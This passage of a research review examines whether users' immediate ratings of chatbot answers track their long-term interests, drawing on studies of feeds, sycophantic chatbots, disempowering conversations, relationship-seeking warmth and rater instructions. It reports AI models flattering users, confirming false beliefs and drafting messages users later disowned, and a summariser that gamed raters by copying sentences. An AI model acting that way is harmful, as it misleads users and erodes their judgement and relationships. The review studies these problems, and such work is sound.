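A more ordinary conflict arises when people enjoy something they don't endorse. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) mention smokers who enjoy smoking but despise the habit. They also imagine a person who keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. Each time, the chatbot suggests that the other person is probably busy. None of the replies is wrong, and each is likely to earn a good rating. But after some weeks the user has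 put off looking honestly at the situation, and you couldn't detect that delay from the rating of any single reply.

### What happened with online feeds

Social media companies faced this problem before chatbot developers did. They rank posts largely by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply or keep watching. Kleinberg and colleagues ask what happens when a company ranks posts this way only to please its users. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest hoped someone would take it away.

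In their model, a reflective self decides whether to visit the platform, but an impulsive self can keep the user there. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Separately, each item has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item whatever the reflective self wants. An item is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes is worth W elsewhere. On average, a visit then gives

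items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the extra items the user couldn't resist. The table shows the results when v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5.

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
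| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Above 0.8, a visit would have negative net value for the user, so the user stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only how strongly its content hooks people, the setting that keeps them longest leaves them with zero net value. This holds for any starting values that make the platform worth visiting.

A long visit can also be a good sign. With p at 0 and q at 0.8, the user again views five items on average, but the net value is 10 instead of 1. A company that sees only the length of visits can't tell the two cases apart. Content that hooks people may also be more valuable to them, in which case engagement and value can rise together for a while before they diverge.

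Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for such a gap on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the first 10 tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the 10 latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

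Users rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets were much angrier and more hostile towards the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when tweets are ranked this way.

The researchers then re-ranked each user's 20 or so tweets by what the user had said they wanted to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. Users may have been choosing comfort over exposure to other views, which may or may not have been in their interest. The pool of tweets may also have held few civil ones from the other side, because it was small and ranking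 had already selected half of it for engagement.

More recent evidence suggests that it matters which kinds of behaviour a company counts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.302. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a slight negative correlation with users' own values (−0.150). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

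Epstein and colleagues found that people tended to like and repost posts that fit their values. The posts they replied to fit much less well, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with their values, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this weighting leads the algorithm to show people more of what they object to, but they haven't run a causal test of this explanation, and their data on individual behaviour come from only 149 people.

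The comparison between feeds and chatbots is limited because feeds learn mostly from what people do, whereas preference data records what people judge to be better. A thumbs up is closer to a like, or to an answer in Milli and colleagues' survey, than to an angry reply. Preference labels should therefore be a better guide to a person's values than time spent in conversation. But people also give these labels in the moment, and the full solution that a student sincerely prefers at 11 p.m. may not serve her long-term interests.

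### What is in a person's interest?

To claim that a student's preference conflicts with her interest, one needs an account of what her interest is. The simplest account is that her interest lies in getting what she prefers. This account fits preference data best, but it has trouble with people who change their minds. If she prefers to be given the solution tonight but preferred an explanation last week, the account needs a further rule for deciding which preference counts.

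On a second account, a person's long-term interests are what she would prefer if she knew the consequences and had thought about them calmly. Kleinberg and colleagues take a similar view, treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. But nobody can observe an informed preference directly, so a developer has to guess what she would think if she knew more, and may mistake its own opinions for hers.

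Other accounts measure a person's interests by her experience, adding up pleasure and subtracting pain over time. Kahneman and colleagues weight every moment equally, regardless of when it occurs, so present bias is a mistake on their measure. Their method applies where someone has already judged, on other grounds, that experience is the right thing to measure, and they do not claim that pleasure is all that matters.

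Finally, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, may be good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Anderson and colleagues draw on two such views. Aristotle held that people flourish by acting virtuously, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum stresses achieving one's full human potential.

The accounts often lead to the same conclusion, but they differ if the student has already earned enough marks to pass, dislikes the subject and will never use it again.

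| Account | She will need the subject | She dislikes it and won't need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied preferences | Solution tonight, explanation if asked last week | Solution |
| Informed preferences | Explanation, if she would still want it after calm thought | Solution, unless she values understanding for itself |
| Experience | Explanation, by 9 to 6 if the numbers above measure pleasure | Solution |
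| Objective goods | Explanation | Explanation, unless something else, such as rest, matters more |

If a student needs to know the subject, a developer can favour the explanation without settling an unresolved philosophical dispute. Otherwise the developer has to take a side, and it usually won't know whether she needs the subject or not.

### The objection from paternalism

The student is an adult, and she asked for the solution. Giving her something else requires a justification, and a developer has good reason to doubt that it has one, because it doesn't know her circumstances. She may have three other exams that week, or a sick child, and have sensibly decided not to prioritize this exam. Her prompt and her click would look the same as those of a student who was just impatient.

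Knowing more would not settle the matter, because people are entitled to make some bad choices. If a student makes a choice that could cause her to fail an exam, her friends may tell her that she is making a mistake, but they have no right to decide for her.

Present bias shows that a person can judge the same choice differently at different times, but it doesn't show which judgement is right. A week ahead, she can easily favour hard work because she isn't tired yet. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe such a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they assume that the reflective set should take priority.

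The objection grows stronger as more people are affected. A friend who withholds an answer affects one person, who can argue back, while a company that trains the same judgement into a model applies it to millions, many of whom will never learn what the model withheld. Companies also have their own interests, and one that earns more from longer conversations could easily persuade itself that they are good for people. Relying on what users say they want gives some protection against that.

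### Where a warrant could come from

Anderson and colleagues try to answer the objection by letting users choose. They want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. The user would pick a role for the model: a concierge who does the task, a collaborator who helps think it through, or a coach who challenges the user. The model would briefly explain any pushback, and the user could overrule it or leave the mode.

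A student who has chosen the coach has asked for hints herself, so the model isn't imposing a view on her. But she can switch to the concierge at 11 p.m., when present bias is strongest, and locking her into the coach would mean imposing a view on her after all. People who never opt in would still get a model trained on immediate approval. Anderson and colleagues also concede that defaults and labels would steer users even if they were formally free to choose. Their comparison with a parent who refuses a child's requests for sweets doesn't support their case, because adults haven't given chatbots a parent's authority. Their examples of therapists and mentors fit better, since people usually choose to see them.

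Another reply is that a developer can't avoid choosing whose judgement counts. If it trains on immediate ratings, it gives all the weight to what people want at the moment of reading and none to what they wanted last week. That is a choice, even if nobody made it deliberately. This reply undermines the idea that immediate ratings are neutral, but it doesn't show that another choice would be better. Giving people what they asked for is also still different from giving them something else for their own good.

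The most promising justification for overriding what a person prefers now is their own judgement at another time. Suppose a student wants the answer now, but said last week that she wanted hints and says after the exam that hints would have served her better. A developer who favours hints is following her own judgement over a passing mood, and doesn't need a theory of the good life to do so.

However, later judgements have faults too. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. Doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination in a randomly chosen half of them. The extra minute was mildly unpleasant, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before. The patients who had the extra minute felt more discomfort in total, yet they rated the whole procedure as less bad than the others did. People tend to judge an episode by its worst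 moment and its end, and to ignore how long it lasted. A user who looks back on months of conversations with a chatbot may do the same.

Advice may also affect the later judgements used to assess it. Someone who left a job because a chatbot encouraged them to may defend the decision because they have already made it.

A developer needs less justification for having a model tell people something than for having it withhold something. If a student asks for the full solution to a problem, the model could give it and add that copying it won't prepare her for the exam. That would correct her if she expected copying to help, and leave the choice with her. Refusing because she seems impatient would need much stronger justification, such as her own request the week before that the model not give her full solutions. Preference datasets seldom contain such information.

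## Does approval in the moment predict how people fare later?

The student with the exam is invented. To find out whether real people approve of answers that later serve them badly, a researcher would record what people thought of an answer when they read it, follow them for weeks or months, and compare how they fared with similar people who got a different answer. Each study so far does part of this. One covers a great many real conversations but has no data on users after the conversation ends. Others follow people for several weeks but rely mostly on their own reports of how they feel.

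### Thumbs up for conversations that could mislead

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", which happens when a conversation leaves a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell this person that the forest is only scrubland, talk them into putting economic growth first when they care more about the environment, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their position.

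A transcript seldom shows a person's values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could have one of these effects. They compare it to the position of a doctor, even a good one, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands their own health. Claude Opus 4.5 read the conversations that passed a quick screening and rated the potential in each as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the rating is moderate if Claude endorsed a questionable belief during the conversation, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information.

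About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer still. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Claude seldom made things up in these conversations. More often, users asked it to confirm something they already suspected, it did so, and they built on the answer.

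A separate sample contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the sample as a whole.

This result calls for caution for several reasons. Users choose whether to rate, and those who do may be unusual. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose during the year, and the researchers can't tell whether the change was in Claude, in its users, or only in the users who leave ratings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it. The severity labels are also uncertain. Claude's labels were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. It counts mistaking "mild" for "moderate" as agreement,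 and the comparison of thumbs ratings depends on telling those two levels apart.

Ratings may also vary by topic, since someone who asks whether their partner loves them may rate more generously than someone whose spreadsheet still doesn't work. Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern held within every subject area, although they publish only the combined figures. But nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. The researchers conclude only that ratings should have been lower if users had noticed this potential and disliked it.

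### Ratings after the harm had shown

A few conversations contained signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations in the December sample, there were signs that the user had acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, there were signs that the user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to complain that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since a person who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

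Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief. They gave far fewer than average to conversations in which they had acted against their values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs.

Part of this difference comes from the definitions. The researchers identified actions against a person's values largely by looking for regret, and people who express regret tend to press thumbs down. Most of the people who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to complain. Even so, the result suggests that a rating can reflect harm if the person knows about the harm before giving it. Someone who rates a drafted message before sending it, or who never learns that the conspiracy was imaginary, will leave the same kind of rating as a satisfied user.

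### Whether a reward model shares the users' leaning

Thumbs-up ratings do harm only if a developer trains on them, so Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to lead a chatbot to take over a person's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used best-of-N selection to see which replies the reward model scored highest.

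The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as N grew. Alternatives were available, because a selector that always avoided disempowering replies lowered the share. The reward model therefore neither reproduced the users' apparent liking for such replies nor corrected for it. A developer who relied on it would keep whatever tendency the language model already had to produce them.

The researchers used artificial prompts, which they had picked because they drew bad replies from another Claude model that had been told to behave badly. They also found that their grader model sometimes labeled nearly identical replies differently, so they could have missed a weak leaning in either direction.

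### Advice that takes the user's side

Only an experiment can show whether an agreeable answer causes the higher rating. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post about a personal conflict. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The participants then read an AI reply that sided either with the writer or with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that either sided with them or criticised them. The table compares the people who got an agreeable chatbot with those who got a critical one.

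| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right (7-point scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (7-point scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the chatbot again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People gave higher ratings to the advice that left them less willing to apologise or make amends. They also described the agreeable chatbot as objective and fair about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many of them did not notice it was flattering them.

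In the experiment on people's own conflicts, the comparison in the table does not separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism, because nobody talked to a neutral chatbot. The researchers had instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". This scolding may have made people more willing to apologise, rather than the flattery making them less willing, and people may have rated the critical chatbot lower because they disliked being scolded. Nobody had judged who was at fault in these conflicts either, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

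Cheng, Lee and colleagues also measured intentions a few minutes after the conversation. They didn't find out whether anyone later apologised or how the other person reacted.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, later compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which the earlier experiments lacked. After 1,099 people each had one conversation about a conflict, the two groups did not differ in how much they blamed the other person or in how well they considered that person's perspective. Blaming someone isn't the same as refusing to apologise, so the two findings can both be right. But the later result makes it more likely that some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the harshness of the critical chatbot.

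### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues then followed 1,364 US adults over time, randomly assigning each to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged the user's views, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from topics about decisions that may be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers offered these topics because uncritical support is most likely to do damage there. A second model removed any flattery from the neutral chatbot's replies.

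After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated it as more helpful than people who used the neutral chatbot rated theirs. They also felt better and more understood, and said more often that they would act on the advice. A developer who looked only at these ratings would choose the sycophantic chatbot. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the same two groups compared on measures of life outside the conversation.

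| Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot | Difference | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |

Satisfaction with social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a small gap. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends, because the drop in satisfaction went along with a narrowing gap between how understood people felt by the chatbot and by other people.

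The researchers had named four main outcomes in advance, and three showed no effect: feeling understood by others, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above others. The fourth was whether people would rather take a personal problem to the chatbot or to friends and family. People still preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a 7-point scale if they had the sycophantic chatbot. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so another team should repeat that finding before anyone relies on it.

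Still, people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one in session after session, and no measure in the table shows that it helped them more. The trial gives fairly good evidence that the ratings overstated the benefit, and weaker evidence that the chatbot did harm.

People may also know what they are choosing. In another of the team's experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Choosing comfort isn't a mistake if that is what someone wants, but a preference label doesn't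 show whether they chose a chatbot for comfort or for good advice.

Users object to flattery once it becomes obvious. Cheng, Lee and colleagues mention that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, drew a public backlash for being "overly sycophantic". We can't tell from the backlash whether paid raters would have liked the same replies.

### Appeal that fades with use

If the first impression of a chatbot wears off, early ratings will mislead a developer even about later ratings. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot acted to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings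 or showing a personal interest. They added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations or subtracted it, in five strengths from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). This gives finer control than written instructions, and users can't undo it through conversation.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had gradually fallen while ratings of the cold ones had risen. A reward model trained on first-day ratings would therefore learn a preference for warmth nearly three times as large as the one the same people showed a month later. The early ratings did correctly predict which versions people would find more engaging at the end.

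The ratings also depended on what participants were asked. When Kirk and colleagues asked how helpful the chatbot was, the warm and cold versions scored almost the same, and this didn't change over the month. A developer who asked only about helpfulness would have missed the temporary advantage. But asking about helpfulness doesn't always avoid this problem, because participants in the three-week trial rated sycophantic advice as more helpful.

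Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate strengths of warmth, which fits the public reaction to GPT-4o. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a strength of 0.28, so commercial chatbots were already somewhat warm.

As the warm versions lost some of their appeal, people became more attached to them. Users of these versions reported about 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues see a split between wanting and liking, as in Robinson and Berridge's work on addiction. They acknowledge that excitement also wears off in good friendships while attachment deepens, but reply that good friendships also make people feel better understood over time, whereas in their trial that feeling declined, and fastest with the warm versions. However, most of the rise in sadness came in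 the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological and social health, so neither the early enthusiasm nor the later attachment was a sign that they were getting better. The result also does not support the idea that the warm versions harmed people's health in that time.

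### Looking back on a pattern of use

A person may approve of every answer a chatbot gives and still dislike their combined effect. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask a chatbot for a verdict on a personal question instead of help in thinking it through. The researchers call this using the chatbot as an oracle. An example is asking whether a manager was unfair, rather than what might make the manager's criticism fair or unfair.

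The researchers had 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude submit their chat histories, 140,834 messages in total, to a tool that sorted the messages and showed each person a report on their habits. Before seeing the report, only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common kind of use, and most overestimated how often they asked for help with their own thinking. Afterward, 35 expressed surprise, one said it "felt a little gross" to see how often they had asked what to do, and 19 said they would rely less on AI for verdicts.

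When the researchers asked directly, 25 people said they used AI about the right amount, 23 said they used it more than they would like, and 4 said less. Seven planned to use it for more things.

The wording of the report may have influenced these reactions, although the researchers tried not to steer anyone and never mentioned possible harms. The report divided people's messages into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would want a high score on the first. Only 52 of the 139 people who qualified for the study completed it, and they may have been more curious or more uneasy about their habits than the rest.

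Their regret is also about the habit and doesn't show that the advice was bad. None of them learned from the report whether a verdict they had followed turned out well. The study does show that ratings of single answers leave out something people care about once they see it. The person in Anderson and colleagues' example, who keeps asking about a romantic interest, could rate every reply honestly and still be dismayed by how often they had asked.

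### The same answers under two questions

An appendix to *LLMs as Oracles* comes closest to directly comparing immediate preferences with preferences that have a longer-term goal in mind. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train four small open models to give fewer verdicts and more help with reasoning. They then recruited 200 crowdworkers, 198 of whom passed a check for bots, and showed each of them ten prompts with one answer from the original model and one from the retrained version. They asked one randomly chosen group which answer they would prefer, and asked the other group to choose as if they wanted to think the situation through and reach their own view.

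The first group picked the retrained model's answer 46% of the time, and the second group picked it 53% of the time. Training can enlarge small differences like this one, as described earlier. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either kind of answer, and a developer trains it to the optimum with β at 0.1. It would then give the less oracular answer about 17% of the time if trained on the first group's labels, and about 77% if trained on the second group's.

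The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears from the published figures. The researchers report a probability of 0.006 that chance alone would move the first group at least this far from 50%, and 0.048 for the second. These are roughly the values one gets by treating all 1,980 choices as independent, but each person made ten choices, which are likely to resemble one another. If the correlation between one person's choices were just 0.05, the second group's figure would rise to about 0.10, and one could no longer say with much confidence that this group preferred the retrained model. The evidence for the seven-point difference between the groups is stronger, since its probability under chance would be about 0.01 with the same correction.

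It's also doubtful that the second question measured a long-term preference. The researchers gave participants a goal that practically described the retrained model's answers, then asked which answer suited it. Participants still chose the original answer 47% of the time. The researchers didn't ask participants about their own long-term goals, and the prompts came from other people, so participants were raters rather than users. They didn't act on either answer, and the researchers didn't contact them again.

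The experiment shows that the question a developer asks can change which answer wins, even when the answers stay the same. Reward models trained in the usual way may also score verdicts higher. When Cheng, Lam and colleagues scored the retrained models with a reward model called ArmoRM, the versions that had moved furthest from giving verdicts scored lowest. The researchers suggest that this was because those versions asked more clarifying questions, which help the user less in the moment. The retraining may also have made the answers worse in other respects. Anthropic's reward model had shown no clear preference on a similar question, so reward models evidently differ on this.

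### Later opinions and later outcomes

Much of what these studies measure afterwards is also opinion, such as how satisfied people are with their friends, how sad they feel when a conversation ends, or whether they would like to use AI less. People can be wrong about their own past experience, as the colonoscopy patients showed. But a later opinion has the advantage that the person has had time to learn something since the first one.

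A few measures are closer to behaviour, such as how often people ask a chatbot for a verdict. Cheng, Lam and colleagues went back to the messages from the three-week trial and counted these requests. They made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 4.4% to the neutral one and 5.5% to the challenging one. With the sycophantic chatbot, their share rose over the three weeks. People seem to ask for more verdicts when a chatbot takes a definite position, whether or not it agrees with them.

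*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, describes another trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that the trial found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. People don't follow advice blindly, though. *Tailored to you* also describes an experiment in which few people took moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

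The null results on well-being are fairly consistent. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in users' emotional well-being between their three kinds of chatbot, which they note agrees with other recent trials of similar length, including Phang and colleagues' trial of ChatGPT use. Supporters of warm or agreeable chatbots can fairly point out that these trials found no decline in well-being, though critics can reply that people liked the chatbots much more than this result would justify.

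People tend to rate chatbots higher when the chatbots agree with them or seem to care about them, but the trials that followed users for several weeks found no corresponding lasting benefit. Signs of later harm are fewer, smaller and mostly self-reported. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that an answer helped someone, though it isn't evidence of harm either.

None of these studies checked whether a quarrel ended, a friendship survived or a new job suited the person who took it. The longest trial described here lasted about a month, and such outcomes can take years to appear.

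## Can better instructions make raters' labels more reliable?

In the experiment on verdicts and reasoning, changing the question changed which answers crowdworkers preferred. Developers write that question and the raters' guide, train the raters and design the form, so they can try to improve labels without waiting to see an answer's consequences. Two OpenAI projects on summarising text, published a year apart, give some idea of how much this can help.

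### Raters who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each kind of text, raters picked the best of four summaries up to 60,000 times. In a few lines of instructions, the researchers described a good summary as useful, accurate on the important points and clear on its own, and a bad one as containing information that wasn't in the text. They added about 100 examples that they had judged themselves.

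The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They liked summaries consisting of just the first three sentences of the text even better.

The instructions partly explain why raters favoured copied sentences. They penalised inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But this doesn't explain why raters ranked copied sentences above summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying because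 that check is quick and easy.

The researchers didn't catch this in time, because labels went into training almost as soon as raters produced them. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, filtered out freelancers who did badly on test questions. But the right answers came from a small group of trusted raters, so if they also liked copying, the filter would have favoured freelancers who shared that preference.

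Raters did follow a rule about something easy to see. In a separate task on writing cheerful stories, the instructions told them never to choose sexually explicit text. One night a coding error reversed the reward, so the model was rewarded for what raters rejected, and it learned to write only sexually explicit text.

### A year of closer supervision

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* set out to fix the mismatch. New raters went through paid training on summaries that the researchers had already judged, and for some pairs they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. The guide now listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from conveying the essence of the post down to matching its style. It gave no fixed rule for weighing one quality against another,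 which raters were supposed to learn through practice and feedback. They could ask the researchers questions in a chat room, in office hours and sometimes on video calls. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, and fired those who performed worst.

The table compares agreement on Reddit summaries in the two projects. The figures in brackets are corrected for chance, as before, so 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is full agreement.

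| | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters with researchers | 38% (17%) | 77% on a shared subset (54%), about 73% overall (46%) |
| Raters with one another | 46% (28%) | 72% (44%) |
| Researchers with one another | 61% (48%) | 73% (46%) |

The 2019 figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% as the agreement between raters and researchers on summaries, but the appendix gives it as the agreement among raters. The appendix is probably right, because the small margin of error on the 46% fits the larger number of items that several raters judged.

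In 2019, raters agreed with one another more than they agreed with the researchers, which could happen if many raters shared a habit such as rewarding copying. Chance may explain some of that difference, because the researchers had judged only 100 items. The difference had disappeared by 2020. Adjusted for chance agreement, the researchers' agreement with one another was about the same in both years, so the task itself probably hadn't become much easier.

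Better instructions don't account for all of the improvement. The 2020 team also used larger models, shorter summaries and a filtered set of posts, and it collected labels in batches, which left time to check them. It left ties out of the agreement rates. It also kept the raters who agreed with the researchers, and nobody measured the same raters before and after training, so some of the gain comes from selection.

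Raters' preferences also changed. In 2019, they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time. In 2020, summaries made of extracts from Reddit posts did poorly. Raters still preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the published summaries, but the researchers checked these cases by hand and mostly agreed with the raters. Some of what had looked like rater error in 2019 may therefore have been sound judgement.

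Higher agreement didn't always make the labels more useful either. When the 2020 team left out workers who agreed less with the researchers, the reward model did not improve.

### Who decides what "better" means

Raters' agreement with researchers is a sensible target if the researchers know what a good answer is. That is a fair assumption for short summaries, but less so for advice about a quarrel or responses to a request that might be dangerous.

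Bai and colleagues mostly left these decisions to raters. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down. If that is right, a detailed guide would keep raters from using the intuitions that make them worth paying for. But leaving the decisions to raters also led to the low agreement described earlier.

Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors detailed instructions, including what to do when good qualities conflict. The team put helpfulness first while collecting training labels, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". If a user asked for help with something harmful, a conscientious contractor could therefore prefer one answer in training and another in the evaluation without changing their mind. The team found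 it hard to decide when a model should refuse, and left that problem to later work.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, with 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Raters picked the best reply overall, but in a separate task they tried to make Sparrow break one particular rule and then judged whether it had. To test whether specific rules help, the researchers had raters judge the same conversations against both the specific harm rules and a general rule about harm. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters' agreement was 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any of the specific rules and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one.

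Rules also helped the reward model. A model given the text of each rule was better at spotting broken rules than one trained only to label whole conversations as safe or unsafe. It scored 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the other model, where guessing would score 0.5. With half the data, it still scored 0.81. Both models learned from the same rule-by-rule labels, so the advantage came from giving the model the rules and from its different design, not from more reliable raters.

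Specific rules miss harms their writers didn't anticipate. When raters tried to get Sparrow to do anything harmful, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered. Some problems appear only across many conversations. A chatbot can obey a rule against stereotypes in every reply and still seldom mention women when people ask about notable scientists. On one test of gender stereotypes, where 0 means no bias in either direction, Sparrow's score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after training.

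Even a short rule needs interpretation. In one conversation, a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, then said they wanted someone kind, "like you". Sparrow replied that it was clearly not a male. Researchers who had helped write the paper needed a discussion to settle how to judge this reply. One objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A colleague pointed out that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend. Another noticed that Sparrow seemed to imply it had some other gender.

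Stricter instructions can make raters agree more often without making their labels better reflect what they think. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a gentle one. Two raters picked at random will agree 52% of the time. If the developer adds a rule that gentle answers are better, and 90% of raters follow it, agreement rises to 82%. But the gentle answer now wins even though most raters liked it less, and the labels fairly accurately record what the developer wanted.

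That may be what a developer needs. A majority vote is a poor way to decide whether a medicine is safe, and a company may have good reasons to set its own policy on dangerous requests. Outsiders can also inspect and criticize written rules, which they can't do with the private standards of 40 contractors. Glaese and colleagues wrote their rules with advice from legal and other experts, and say that users and affected groups should have more input in future. But a developer that tells raters what to prefer can't cite their agreement as evidence that people share its view.

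### Teaching people to choose as the algorithm assumes

Reward models rely on an assumption about how people turn their values into choices. Researchers usually try to make that assumption more realistic, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to make people's choices fit it.

Their participants compared short paths in a simple delivery game. The vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 when it reaches a red marker. Suppose it starts five moves from the marker. On one path, it drives three moves away and collects two coins, for a total of −1. On the other, it drives three moves towards the marker and collects nothing, for a total of −3. Someone who adds up the points within each path prefers the one with the coins. But someone who judges the driver's decisions prefers the path towards the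 marker, because the detour leaves the vehicle eight moves away instead of two and lowers its final score by 4 points.

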